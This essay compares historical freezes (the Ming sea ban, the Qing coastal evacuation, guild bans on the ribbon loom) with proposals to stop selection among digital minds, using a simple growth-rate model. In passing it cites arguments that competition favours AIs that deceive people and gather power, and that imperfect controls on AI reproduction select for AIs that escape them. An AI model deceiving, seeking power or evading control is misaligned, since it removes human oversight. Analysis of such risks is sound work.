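# Historical attempts to freeze technology or competition, and what they suggest about stopping selection among digital minds

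## What it means to freeze a technology or a competition

Rulers, guilds and religious communities have repeatedly tried to hold back a technology, or the competition that spreads it, to preserve a way of life they valued. China's Ming emperors banned private sea trade. Guilds, which were chartered associations of masters with the exclusive right to practise a trade in a town, resisted new machines and methods. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government of Japan from 1603 to 1867, controlled firearms. Amish congregations still decide which technologies their members may use. Some philosophers and scientists think that somebody will have to stop a competitive process among digital minds. Has anyone ever stopped any competitive process for good, and would the answer be any guide to digital minds?

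A freeze is a deliberate attempt to stop a technology, or a form of competition, from spreading or developing further. This definition includes failed attempts, such as a ban that everyone ignored, but excludes the many inventions that died because nobody wanted them.

### Digital minds, and why anyone would stop selection among them

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so whoever has the hardware can copy it, alter it and run it at different speeds. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) includes two types: uploads, which are hypothetical minds that began as human brains and now run as programs, and artificial general intelligence, which engineers might build on principles that have little to do with the brain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 experts, uses the term more narrowly, for a computer system capable of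 subjective experience. The median respondent thought such systems 90% likely to be possible in principle, and the group put the chance that someone creates one by 2100 at 65%, though the survey notes that people who find digital minds likely or important may be overrepresented among respondents. Whether digital minds feel anything matters a great deal for how good or bad a future full of them would be, but it doesn't affect whether some kinds multiply faster than others, so the wider definition is more useful for questions about competition.

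The case for stopping selection rests on a worry that the digital minds that multiply fastest may not be ones anybody would want. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines uploads that shed leisure, play and possibly consciousness because these make them less efficient. He argues that if free competition leads there, only a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level) could prevent it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects rivalry between companies and between armies to favour AIs that deceive people and gather power. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the open environment. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers a critic who agrees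 that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks they have overstated how near it is.

### What a freeze aims at, and whom it binds

A freeze can target a tool, such as the gun, or an activity, such as trading by sea, whatever ships and instruments the traders use. It can also target the competition that makes them valuable, such as wars that reward the side with more guns or markets that reward the merchant with cheaper cargo.

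Freezing a technology and freezing a competition call for different work. A tool is a physical object that officials can count, register and lock up. But if the competition goes on, so does the demand, and people will look for a substitute or a way around the controls. Ending the competition would remove the demand, and a ruler might then hardly need to search for the tool. However, an activity is harder to police than an object because it leaves less physical evidence, and a profitable one pays for its own concealment. Competition also usually involves parties that no single authority commands. Hendrycks allows that global coordination could prevent competitive struggles and so thwart natural selection among AIs, but he calls the coordination required "unprecedented".

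The argument about digital minds mostly concerns competition rather than any particular program. Competition is harder to define in a rule than a tool such as a musket, which an inspector can recognise. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls, and they want one in place before anyone tries to control replication or reshape selection. A historical ban on a tool is therefore only indirectly relevant to digital minds, unless the people who imposed it also addressed the rivalry behind the tool.

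It also matters whom the freeze binds. A group that binds only itself needs its members' consent, or at least their willingness to stay, and its main sanction is to shut people out. Outsiders can carry on, so the group cannot stop a competition in the wider world. At most, it can keep its own members out of the competition and still survive. A ruler who binds everyone in a territory can in principle end the competition inside his borders, but he needs inspectors, informers and courts to compel people who never agreed and who may lose by obeying. Guilds fall between the two, because the masters bound themselves by agreement and their charter let them bind other people in the town as well.

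A computing firm that declines to build a certain kind of mind restrains only itself. Bostrom has in mind a freeze that binds everyone, which a world authority could impose if it controlled all copying. Evidence that small communities can restrain themselves for a century would not show that anyone could impose such a freeze.

### Selection and its three conditions

Selection is change in a population that occurs because some inherited variants multiply faster than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry calls this broad use of the word "capacious" because it covers Darwin's whole process rather than one factor in it. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of when this process occurs, reducing Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive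 and reproduce at different rates (unequal multiplication), and offspring resemble their parents (inheritance).

Nothing in that list requires genes or life, as Hendrycks illustrates with web browsers. Early browsers differed in what they could do, and each new version kept most of the previous one. Users downloaded some browsers far more than others, and features that attracted users, such as tabs and pop-up blocking, spread. In 2022 Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer and moved to a successor that uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Browsers had no drive to reproduce, but the population still changed because people did the copying and discarding.

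Digital minds would meet the conditions at least as easily. Developers would make different kinds for different jobs and build each generation from the last. Some kinds could multiply more than others by copying themselves, or because developers and users routinely replace agents that perform poorly, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists among the selection pressures on AI agents. A freeze that only forbade digital minds to copy themselves would not prevent this second kind of selection.

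Since selection needs all three conditions, removing any one would stop it. An authority could require every mind to be identical, scramble what passes from one generation to the next, or ensure that no variant gains by being different. The first two would also stop improvement of any kind. Most historical freezes targeted the third condition by trying to make the forbidden difference unprofitable, while leaving people able to differ and to learn from one another.

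### How fast a rare variant takes over

How long and how tightly a freeze must hold depends on how quickly the forbidden variant would otherwise spread. Suppose the variant's numbers grow at a rate $a$ and everyone else's at a rate $b$. After a time $t$, the variant has multiplied by $e^{at}$ and the rest by $e^{bt}$, so the odds of the variant against the rest have multiplied by $e^{(a-b)t}$, or $e^{st}$, where $s = a-b$ is the variant's growth-rate advantage.

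If the variant starts with a share $p$ of the population, its starting odds are $p/(1-p)$. It makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens after

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a variant begins as one in a million and has an advantage of 1% a year, the logarithm is about 13.8, and dividing that by 0.01 gives about 1,380 years.

The variant is rare for most of that time. After 690 years, half the total, it is still only one in a thousand, and after 1,000 years it is about 2%. It then goes from 2% to half in under four centuries. An observer in year 900 would find it rare and might well conclude that efforts to hold it down had worked, even though nothing was holding it down. Rarity alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has stopped such a process.

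The formula also distinguishes a single purge, which lowers $p$, from a standing penalty, which lowers $s$. If officials seized 999 of every 1,000 carriers in one day and then stopped, the variant would still take over, about 690 years later than before (at the same 1%). If a standing penalty more than offsets the carriers' 1% annual advantage, $s$ turns negative and the variant dwindles. This kind of freeze can work indefinitely, but only while someone keeps enforcing the penalty. When enforcement lapses, $s$ goes back up and the variant grows again from whatever share is left.

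This assumes that $s$ stays constant, which it rarely does. Looms and muskets "multiply" when people adopt what they have seen others use, and the advantage changes with prices, wars and skills. Chance also matters while carriers are few. One in a million, in a population of a million, is a single individual who may fall ill. So the formula gives the shape and rough scale of the process, but it can't be used to work out when a particular ban will fail.

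A group can lose share without dying out. Bostrom distinguishes a group that loses its resources and goes extinct from one that survives, perhaps with no fall in numbers, as an ever smaller fraction of the whole. If a community grows by 2% a year while its neighbours grow by 3%, its share shrinks every year even though its numbers rise.

Recent formal work on AI, such as *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), also starts from the idea that selection favours whatever inherited behaviour makes a population grow faster. For digital minds, $s$ could be much larger. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Bostrom suggests that the doubling time could be days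 or less. If one variant doubled every ten days while the rest held steady, it would go from one in a million to half the population in about 200 days, and the purge that delayed it by 690 years in the slow example would delay it by 100 days. Hardware would limit the total number of minds, but their shares could still change, since an owner can delete one mind and run another in its place.

### Questions to put to each case

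The same questions apply to every historical freeze. What did the authorities restrict, and what did they hope to protect? Who enforced the restriction, and who gained by breaking it? How long did it last on paper, and how long did people follow it in practice? What ended it, or what keeps it going?

The closest thing to a measure of $s$ in the historical record is who gained. If smuggling one cargo pays more than a year of honest fishing, the advantage is large, and only a heavy penalty will cancel it. It especially matters whether the enforcers were among those who gained.

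A ban's duration needs two figures because a law can stay on the books after it stops having an effect. Duration on paper runs from the ban's issue to its repeal, while duration in practice is the time during which the ban kept the banned activity rare. A decree that officials enforced for ten years and then ignored for ninety before its repeal lasted a hundred years on paper and ten in practice. Any argument about stopping selection depends on duration in practice, which is much harder to establish. The evidence often consists of seizures, trials and officials' complaints, all of which depend on how hard the authorities were looking, so a rise in arrests may mean more smuggling or better policing.

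Freezes come under pressure from inside and from outside. A leak is banned activity that continues inside the area where the ban applies. It keeps the variant's share above zero and changes the variant's traits. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises a warning by Müller and his co-authors that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it, much as antibiotics have left behind resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete". Smuggling probably shows a milder form of the same effect, since patrols that catch the slow boats leave the trade to people with fast ones.

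An outside rival is a power or producer that the ban does not reach and that keeps developing what is banned. Distance or indifference may keep such a rival from doing harm for a long time. But its lead grows every year, and the people under the freeze may not learn how large it is until the rival arrives. Better enforcement at home could in principle reduce leaks, but it does nothing to stop an outside rival.

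Even good answers for all four cases would not give a success rate, because famous freezes are a biased sample. A freeze that succeeded early, before the technology had users or enemies, may have left only a line in a council's minutes, or perhaps nothing. A freeze that failed within a season also left little record. Historians tend to write books about large, long freezes that ended dramatically. Nobody knows whether more successes or more failures are missing, so the famous cases could make freezing look either harder or easier than it was.

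Bostrom describes a similar filter in the history of life. If life died out before observers could evolve on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken history of success, so they couldn't infer the odds from it. The parallel is closest for religious communities. Sociologists can still study the Amish as a living community, while groups that gave up their rules and merged with their neighbours are gone. The survival of the Amish shows that a group can keep such rules for generations, but not how many groups tried and dissolved.

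## The Ming ban on private sea trade, 1371–1567

In 1371, three years after the Ming dynasty took power in China, its founder, the Hongwu emperor, ordered his commander in the coastal province of Zhejiang to keep local people from going to sea on private business. Earlier dynasties had occasionally restricted private sailing, but the Ming kept the restriction in law for almost two centuries. Historians call it the haijin, or "sea ban", a term officials first used in 1521. The ban applied to every subject of the empire, including coastal families who had always lived from the sea and had never agreed to stop.

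### What the emperor banned

The haijin was a growing set of orders rather than a single law. Siu (2022), in *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, counts at least sixty-one that repeated or clarified it before 1567. The earliest forbade private voyages and private contact with foreign states. The Great Ming Code, the dynasty's book of laws, banned the export of goods including horses, weapons, coins and silk, and in 1390 the emperor added gold and silver. From 1404 the court also forbade people to own or build sea-going ships. The orders therefore covered both voyages and the ships used to make them, which inspectors could see and count.

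Some of the rules were short-lived. Coastal fishing was illegal from 1384 to 1437 and legal afterwards. In 1394 the court banned the sale and use of foreign goods, but selling them was legal for most of the dynasty, and so was carrying cargo along the coast. Anyone who went abroad and leaked information to foreigners faced death, as did anyone who exported weapons or sold people overseas. In the 1520s and 1530s the court threatened people who built two-masted ships with military exile or execution.

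Early enforcement included conscripting and relocating coastal people as well as punishing smugglers. Lim's *From Haijin to Kaihai* (Journal of the British Association for Chinese Studies, 2013) describes how in 1372 a Ming commander forced boat-dwellers and landless people in Zhejiang to register as military households and moved them into coastal garrisons. In 1380 another commander gave offshore islanders until noon to leave. Those who left in time could register as civilians, and the rest became soldiers, a status their children would inherit. In Fujian, to the south, islanders had three days, and many died trying to cross the water on doors and beds.

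The Ming navy emptied islands to cut off anyone who might help foreigners or pirates. But it did not occupy the islands afterwards, and by the sixteenth century smugglers were using them as sheltered harbours that nobody patrolled.

### Tribute, and the reasons for the ban

The emperor still planned to get foreign goods through tribute missions, in which a foreign ruler acknowledged him as overlord and sent gifts. He sent back gifts, often worth more, and let the envoys' party trade. Each mission carried half of a certificate, which port officials matched against the half they kept. Missions from Japan went to Ningbo, those from the Ryukyu Islands to Quanzhou, and those from Southeast Asia to Guangzhou. Trade lasted three to five days and went through government-appointed brokers. Japanese merchants complained of artificially low prices and had nobody to appeal to.

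Because the gifts were generous, tributaries sent missions more often than the schedule allowed, and the court kept reminding them of the rules. Even so, a few official ships could not replace the private trade of earlier dynasties. The Ryukyu kingdom made up part of the shortfall. *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia* (Zurndorfer, 2023) explains that the Ming paid for the kingdom to carry Chinese silk and ceramics to Southeast Asia and bring back pepper and fragrant woods, in effect outsourcing trade that Ming subjects were forbidden to conduct.

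Historians give several motives for the ban. Raiders from western Japan were stealing grain and kidnapping people for sale when the dynasty began, and Hongwu feared the surviving followers of two coastal warlords he had defeated. Zurndorfer adds that Hongwu distrusted foreigners and hoped to recreate the self-sufficient farming villages, with little or no market economy, that early Confucian thinkers had imagined. He was also introducing paper money and probably wanted to keep coins and precious metals in the country.

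Siu thinks this list leaves out profit. Most scholars treat the haijin as a policy against trade, but he argues that the court closed the coast to private merchants partly to keep the revenue from sea trade for itself. That would explain why the early Ming state traded so actively while forbidding its subjects to do so. The court could have had the other motives too, but only the vision of immobile farming villages makes the haijin a freeze to preserve a way of life. Later officials could weigh security and revenue against new circumstances, and many did. The policy survived their objections largely because it was "ancestral law", which an emperor could hardly repeal without insulting the founder.

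### The state voyages were a separate matter

The haijin was separate from the end of Zheng He's voyages, though popular accounts often conflate the two. Zheng He, a eunuch admiral, led large state fleets to Southeast Asia and across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433. The ban was more than thirty years old when he first sailed, but he did not break it, because it applied to private voyages and his ships belonged to the emperor.

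A dispute over money was a major reason the voyages ended. The Yongle emperor, who launched them, kept the income for his own household but made his civil officials find the money for the ships, as well as for his wars and building projects. The officials objected for years, and he imprisoned some of them. When a child came to the throne in 1435, the officials governed in his name and stopped the expeditions. After the Mongols captured this emperor in battle in 1449, the court gave priority to the northern frontier in both attention and spending. When a later emperor took an interest in new voyages, senior officials had the records of the old ones destroyed.

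The court stopped sending out the emperor's ships, but the haijin, the ban on private sea trade, continued for about another 130 years. The end of the state voyages may have weakened the ban, because the state no longer had overseas trade of its own to protect from private competitors. In 1431 the court refused a request from Zhejiang to allow fishing in coastal waters, but in 1437 it granted a similar request from a neighbouring region. This gave fishing boats there a lawful reason to be at sea, whatever else they carried. Smuggling gangs begin to appear in official records at about this time.

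### How the ban leaked, 1437–1547

For the next century, enforcement depended mostly on how frightened the court was. In 1449 a rebel named Huang Xiaoyang besieged Guangzhou with more than three hundred ships, and the court reissued the ban that year and twice more around 1460. When the danger passed, officials enforced it less strictly. A Korean official shipwrecked in China later in the fifteenth century found that merchants in the south-eastern ports sailed abroad and sold foreign goods openly.

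The people who were supposed to enforce the ban often profited from breaking it. Most of the smuggling cases that the government punished between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers. This may partly reflect whom the government chose to pursue, but officials also had a clear incentive to take part. A provincial treasury earned nothing from smuggled cargo and had to pay for patrols, while an official who allowed the smuggling could take a fee or tax the trade under another name.

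Guangdong, the province around Guangzhou, did this with the court's permission. In 1509 the court let provincial officials admit foreign merchants who carried no tribute, and the officials charged a 20% duty. The court restricted the trade in 1514, relaxed the rules in 1517 and tightened them after Chinese and Portuguese ships fought in 1521. Foreign merchants moved to smuggling harbours, and the province lost the revenue. In 1530 its governor, Lin Fu, asked the court to restore the taxed trade. He promised that it would meet the emperor's quotas, pay for defence, relieve the neighbouring province of Guangxi and give local people a living. The emperor agreed. In 1554 Guangdong officials let the Portuguese trade at Guangzhou and settle at Macao, where nearly a thousand of them lived by 1562. Lim calls the haijin "all but a dead letter" in Guangdong by the early sixteenth century.

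Proposals for a general relaxation of the ban were also old by then. Qiu Jun, a scholar from the island of Hainan who died in 1495, had argued that people would always smuggle as long as it was profitable, and that the state would do better to license and tax the trade. The coast was fairly quiet in his day, and nobody at court took up the idea.

### Silver, Shuangyu and the wokou

Silver changed the scale of the problem. China's economy increasingly relied on it, but Chinese mines produced very little. *The Political Economy of the East Asian Maritime World* (2020) describes a boom in Japanese silver mining from the 1520s that drew large numbers of Chinese mariners to Japan. Nakajima (2017) traces how Fujian merchants extended their trading network to Kyushu, in western Japan.

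The court closed the lawful route at this moment. After two rival Japanese missions rioted at Ningbo, it abolished the trade office there in 1523 and suspended missions from Japan. Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese traders then did business beyond officials' reach at places such as Shuangyu, an island harbour off Zhejiang (Lim puts it off Fujian). The advantage of trading illegally, $s$ in the earlier formula, had risen sharply, and the penalty had to rise with it.

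In 1547 the court tried to enforce the ban more strictly and appointed Zhu Wan to clear smugglers from the coasts of Zhejiang and Fujian. He found that the defence system had largely stopped working. Many battalions had less than half their men, and one group of soldiers had gone twenty months without pay. He still attacked the smugglers and their patrons, the wealthy coastal families he called "pirates in gowns and caps". The families had friends at court and engineered his dismissal, and he died in 1550.

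The violence that followed is known as the wokou crisis. "Wokou" means "dwarf bandits" and referred to Japanese pirates, but a Ming compendium of coastal strategy estimated that only several thousand of the several tens of thousands of wokou came from Japan. Most were Chinese, including many from the ports of Fujian and Zhejiang, and their best-known leaders, such as Wang Zhi, were Chinese merchants. In 1555, the worst year, bands crossed the lower Yangzi region at will, plundered all but three of Zhejiang's prefectures (the administrative districts below a province) and threatened Nanjing.

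Observers gave different explanations for how traders became an armed force. Wan Biao, an official from the Ningbo area who lived through the change, said that ships at first traded individually, each with a known owner. Then strong traders began to prey on weak ones, and the weak sought protection under powerful leaders, until fleets of fifty to a hundred ships were both trading and raiding. Other observers blamed debt. Chinese merchants and their influential patrons refused to pay their Japanese suppliers, who collected by force because they could hardly sue over illegal cargo.

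The ban changed who smuggled as well as how many did. Outlaw merchants needed weapons against rivals and patrols, so those who stayed in business were increasingly those who could fight. This resembles the effect that Müller and colleagues warn of, though the coastal traders could also see what was happening and arm themselves deliberately.

### Did strict enforcement cause the piracy?

Ming officials agreed that the haijin, the ban on private sea trade, was connected to the piracy, but they drew opposite conclusions. Some argued that the ban had worked while the dynasty enforced it and that lax enforcement had let the pirates in. They also doubted that legal trade would pacify the pirates. Zhang Shiche, the minister of war at Nanjing, pointed out that Japan had no effective central government, so even a restored tribute agreement might not restrain the raiders. Feng Zhang, another opponent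 of opening the ports, feared that foreigners would buy firearms and gunpowder and use them against China.

The other camp answered that the ban itself had created the pirates. Tang Shu, an official from Zhejiang, wrote that pirates and traders were the same people, who raided when they could not trade. Tang Shunzhi compared sea trade to a mine. A government could close the mine, or it could supervise the digging and tax it. He thought the worst arrangement was to close the mine officially while people kept digging without paying tax.

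In *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, Kung and Ma (2014) compiled historical data on China's coastal prefectures and examined the years 1550–1567, when the government rigorously suppressed private trade. According to Catalyst's *What Can We Learn From 16th Century Pirates?*, a popular summary of the study, pirate attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty.

That jump alone would prove little, because much else was changing along the coast. Kung and Ma therefore compared prefectures. If suppressing trade drives people to piracy, the effect should be strongest where people had the most trade to lose. No record gives the value of all the trade that a ban prevented, so they used each prefecture's suitability for making silk, which foreign buyers wanted, as a proxy. Suitability is a better proxy than actual silk output, because piracy could itself affect output if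 raiders burned workshops or smugglers brought them business.

They then compared how much attacks rose in the two kinds of prefecture under strict enforcement. Because they compared changes, a place that had always attracted pirates would not distort the result. They found that the rise was 1.3 times greater in prefectures more suited to silk. This could mean thirteen extra attacks in a silk-suited prefecture for every ten elsewhere or, read literally, twenty-three. Either way, attacks rose more in the silk-suited prefectures, as Tang Shu would have predicted.

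The comparison controls well for anything that affected the whole coast equally, such as a general decay of the garrisons, but less well for anything that hit silk districts harder at the same time. Silk was one of the main things Japanese silver bought, so a silver boom would have increased the money at stake most in silk districts, even if enforcement had not changed. Silk districts were also richer, which made them better targets once large armed bands existed for any reason. If the ratio reading is right, attacks also rose substantially in the less suitable prefectures, and the difference between the two groups cannot show what caused the part of the rise they shared.

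Kung and Ma count attacks, which does not show how much illegal trade took place. The crackdown could have reduced smuggling while making the remaining smugglers more violent, in which case it would have succeeded as a freeze but done terrible harm. Kung and Ma also suggest that their study helps explain China's later conflicts with the Western powers, but a comparison of prefectures cannot test so large a claim.

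The rest of the evidence also mostly suggests that the ban encouraged piracy. Murakami (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, attributes the growth of Chinese piracy mainly to the ban and the shortage of money, which would make silver partly responsible. During the Jiajing emperor's reign (1522–1566), raiders struck Zhejiang 172 times and Fujian 128 times, but Guangdong, which had its taxed trade, only 38 times. Guangdong is also further from Japan, however, and that may account for some of the difference.

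Defenders of the ban can reply that they wanted the haijin as the founder had run it, before there was a large illegal trade to suppress, and none of this evidence refutes that reply. The 1550s show what happened when a government abruptly enforced a prohibition after a century of neglect, when whole communities already lived by breaking it. They don't show what would have happened if the trade had never been allowed to grow. But a government that has let enforcement lapse faces the situation of the 1550s, and no Ming emperor after the 1430s could still have kept the trade from growing in the first place.

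### The opening at Yuegang, 1567

The Jiajing emperor refused to relax the ban. In 1555 he rebuked his minister of war for forwarding a petition to allow trade. His successor took the throne in 1567 and that year approved a request from the governor of Fujian, Tu Zemin, to let Chinese merchants sail to "the eastern and western oceans". The trade soon settled at Yuegang, which had been Fujian's main smuggling port. The decision does not seem to appear in the dynasty's Veritable Records or its official history, even though the ban was an ancestral law.

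The opening was narrow. Merchants had to register with the government and could leave only from a designated port. Tang Shu had earlier proposed the main features of such a system. Inspectors would search a ship's cargo for forbidden goods before granting a licence, merchants would pay taxes before departure, and ships would go through the same checks on return. Everyone would use one port, so a ship leaving from anywhere else would be smuggling. The government began taxing merchants and ships at Yuegang in 1572. Trade with Siam, Luzon and several other places was now lawful, but trade with Japan, which supplied the silver and tempted merchants most, remained a crime. Officials still used the word haijin for the remaining restrictions, and almost any hint of trouble on the coast could bring back the wider ban for a while.

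Chinese historians such as Lin Renchuan and Dai Yixuan, writing since the 1980s, have read the wokou crisis as a revolt by a rising commercial class against the state, and the opening of trade as that class's victory. Lim disagrees. In her view the court moved step by step and conceded only on its own terms. It put a customs office at Yuegang in 1551, upgraded it to a maritime defence office in 1563 and made the town the seat of a new county in 1566. It could see that taxed trade worked in Guangdong. It waited until its commanders had beaten the large pirate bands, as they had in Zhejiang by 1565, and even then it excluded Japan from the legal trade. She adds that tax reforms of the 1560s required payment in silver, which gave the court a reason to legalise the supply.

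The timing supports her view that the court did not simply surrender to the pirates. A government that was giving in would more likely have done so in 1555, when the pirates were winning. Her evidence that the court deliberately searched for such an arrangement is weaker. She concedes that no source shows it doing so, and that the surviving records do not show whether reformers cited Guangdong as a precedent. The death of a stubborn emperor would explain the date just as well as growing confidence does.

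The two accounts are also closer than they look. The court chose the moment, the port and the conditions, but it faced the decision only because generations of smugglers had refused to stop. *The Political Economy of the East Asian Maritime World* combines the two accounts, reporting that the campaigns of 1548–1557 killed or removed many wokou leaders, but that smuggling proved intractable and the Ming lifted the ban. No foreign power forced the decision, but smuggling had made the ban more trouble than the court thought it was worth.

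Military force and licensed trade probably both helped end the piracy, though the dates don't show how much each contributed. Catalyst credits legal trade, saying that pirates became merchants again after 1567, and some surely did. But the army had already destroyed the largest bands by then, and smaller ones troubled Fujian into the 1570s.

### How long it lasted

On paper the ban on private overseas trade lasted 196 years, from 1371 to 1567. (The first order falls in a lunar month that ran into January 1372, and some historians date the prohibition to 1374, but nothing turns on this.)

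The ban was effective for much less time than it was law, and that period is harder to date. The best case for an effective ban covers about 65 years, from 1371 to the late 1430s, when the state traded on its own account, moved people off the islands and, for most of that time, outlawed even fishing. Even this estimate may be too long, since Chinese merchants kept up trading networks across Southeast Asia during the fifteenth century. Some traded from settlements abroad that the ban had encouraged by making it dangerous to come home. However, *The Political Economy of the East Asian Maritime World* describes China's sea trade as languishing until the 1520s, which would extend the period to about 150 years.

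The disagreement is partly about what counts as rare. Private trade could have been growing since the 1430s from so low a base that it still looked small in 1500, which would fit the formula. On either view, the strict years from 1550 to 1567 add nothing to the total, because the banned trade was common then.

### The Qing evacuation, 1661–1683

A century later the Qing dynasty used a harsher version of the Ming founder's methods. The Qing had taken Beijing in 1644, but Ming loyalists held out in the south. The strongest of them at sea was Zheng Chenggong, known to Europeans as Koxinga, who fought from bases on the Fujian coast and then seized Taiwan from the Dutch. His family lived by maritime trade and drew supplies and recruits from the mainland. In 1661 the Qing government began ordering coastal people to move inland and destroyed what they left behind, to stop the Zheng from trading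 or getting supplies there. The evacuation emptied coastal towns in Fujian and Guangdong, and the government lost the land tax on the fields it had cleared.

The Qing court had a narrower motive than Hongwu's. It wanted to starve an enemy, a goal with a clear end point, while he had wanted to keep his subjects in self-sufficient villages. The evacuation of the coast probably did little to defeat the Zheng, who held Taiwan for more than twenty years after it began and gave up only when a Qing fleet defeated theirs in 1683. The government then let people return and legalised private sea trade in 1684. Iwai (2012), in *International Society after 'The Transformation from Civilized to Barbarian'*, identifies a system of regional maritime customs as one result of the changing policy. The Qing had no ancestral law to get around, and they taxed the merchants almost as soon as the rebels were gone.

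## Guild controls on new machines and methods, from the Middle Ages to the 1860s

In most European towns before the nineteenth century, anyone who wanted to weave cloth or dye silk for sale was supposed to belong to a guild or get an exemption from its rules. A guild was a much smaller authority than the Ming court. Its powers usually ended just outside the town walls, and working masters enforced its rules by inspecting their own competitors. Few guilds tried to stop change in general, and masters who petitioned against one machine might adopt another. The record therefore consists of many separate bans, some of which worked far better than others.

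### How a guild could hold back a machine

A guild had the exclusive right to its trade, so an outsider with a new machine had to persuade an existing master to use it, ask the town council to overrule the guild, or become a master himself, which normally required the guild's approval.

Other rules reduced what a master could gain from a new machine. Many guilds limited how many looms he could own and how many apprentices and journeymen (trained workers who were not yet masters) he could employ. Textile Ranger's *Rules, Routines, and the Restraint of Initiative* (2015), a blog post on medieval French weaving, describes a weaver who could keep three looms for himself and three for each of his sons, all in his own house. This limit was meant to prevent a rich man from taking over the trade by hiring other weavers.

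A limit on workshop size discourages even machines that nobody has thought of yet. An expensive machine pays for itself only if its owner can sell a lot of what it makes, and a master with a small workshop often can't. In the earlier formula, the limit lowers $s$, the growth-rate advantage, for any method that needs a large workshop. But a limit on the number of looms doesn't stop a master from using one that does the work of sixteen, so a guild facing such a loom would need a new rule.

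Guilds could also prescribe how goods were made, including the width of a cloth and the materials a master could use. Their officers inspected workshops and fined masters who broke the rules. If a machine still seemed dangerous, the guild could petition the town council or the prince to ban it. The guild needed such a ban whenever the machine's owner was not a member.

### What masters and rulers got out of it

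The most obvious motive was income. A master had spent years learning his trade, usually on little or no pay, and his reward was that few other people could do the work. If an unskilled worker could do it with a machine, the master's training lost much of its value. Limits on looms and journeymen also kept masters roughly equal by preventing any one of them from growing rich enough to employ the rest. A mastership gave a man a recognised place in the town, which he would lose if he ended up working for wages.

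Guilds gave rulers money and services in return for support. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, mentions the view that guilds collected taxes for city governments and bound apprentices whom the city could use as soldiers, in return for protection. Ogilvie (2004), in *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital*, describes more direct payments in Calw, a small town in the German state of Württemberg, where 22 merchants and dyers formed an association in 1650. They obtained a charter that excluded all other dyers and exporters of worsted, a light woollen cloth. Weavers had to sell to the association at fixed prices. Its members kept and extended these privileges by bribing officials, lending money to princes and lobbying the state's councils.

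Before 1650 anyone with a little capital could trade in worsteds. In 1643, during wartime, a weaver's widow named Magdalena Frohnmüller was exporting them in bulk to neighbouring Baden. The charter made this trade a privilege of the association.

The guild could buy the ruler's support, but so could merchants who wanted to use a new machine. They could also offer loans or taxes, and they were often richer than the craftsmen.

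### The ribbon loom

The ribbon loom was probably the machine that guilds fought longest and over the widest area. On an ordinary loom, a weaver made one ribbon at a time. The new loom, which the English called an engine loom or Dutch loom and the Germans a *Bandmühle* ("ribbon mill"), let one person weave up to sixteen at once by working a lever. It came into use just as the seventeenth-century fashion for covering clothes in ribbons, garters and braid was increasing demand.

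According to a popular story, the town council of Danzig had the inventor of the ribbon loom murdered. The story goes back to a book by Secondo Lancellotti, an Italian abbot, published in Venice in 1636. He reported that a man from Danzig had seen the machine there about fifty years earlier, weaving four to six ribbons at once. By this account, the council feared that the loom would make beggars of many workmen, so it suppressed the machine and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. The account is second-hand and was printed half a century after the supposed killing, and retellings disagree on the decade. The murder is best read as a legend, although it is quite believable that the council suppressed the loom.

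The evidence from the Dutch Republic is better. In *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of Basel between 1670 and 1810, Burghartz states that the Dutch knew the loom from the early seventeenth century, and that the authorities severely restricted its use and banned its export. Dutch looms still reached London and Basel within a few decades.

German ribbon weavers wanted a wider ban. Cologne prohibited the ribbon loom in the 1670s, but merchants could still buy ribbons from towns that allowed it. The councils of Augsburg and Cologne therefore asked the count of Hanau, who had influence in the Holy Roman Empire, to seek a ban across Germany. The imperial authorities declared such a ban useful and necessary in 1681, and the emperor issued it in January 1685. Frankfurt's council confirmed the ban that September, and Hamburg's is said to have ordered a loom burned in public.

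### Basel admits the loom

Basel, a city on the Rhine at the edge of the Empire, was beyond the Empire's reach because it belonged to the Swiss Confederation, which had been legally independent since 1648. In the late sixteenth century, rich Protestant refugees from Flanders and northern Italy had tried to set up silk businesses there with as many as two thousand workers. The clergy would not let them worship in French, the guilds feared for their privileges, and together they had stopped the plan. After 1600 Basel's merchants gradually got around the guilds by giving silk to villagers to weave at home, a system known as putting-out.

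In 1667 a merchant named Emanuel Hoffmann returned to Basel from a long stay in Amsterdam and smuggled in a ribbon loom from Haarlem. He persuaded the council to permit the machine, and by 1670 twenty-two were in use. The Historisches Museum Basel gives a different account of how the loom arrived, in which Hoffmann was a Haarlem wool weaver who designed it and Basel weavers reconstructed it around 1670.

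The number of these looms grew from one to twenty-two in three years, multiplying by about 2.8 each year. If the number of ordinary looms barely changed in that time, a crude estimate of the new loom's growth-rate advantage, $s$, is $\ln(22)/3$, or about 1.03 a year. That is roughly a hundred times the 1% used in the earlier example. Growth from a single machine always looks fast, and it could not have continued at this rate for long. Still, a small fine would not have offset an advantage of that size.

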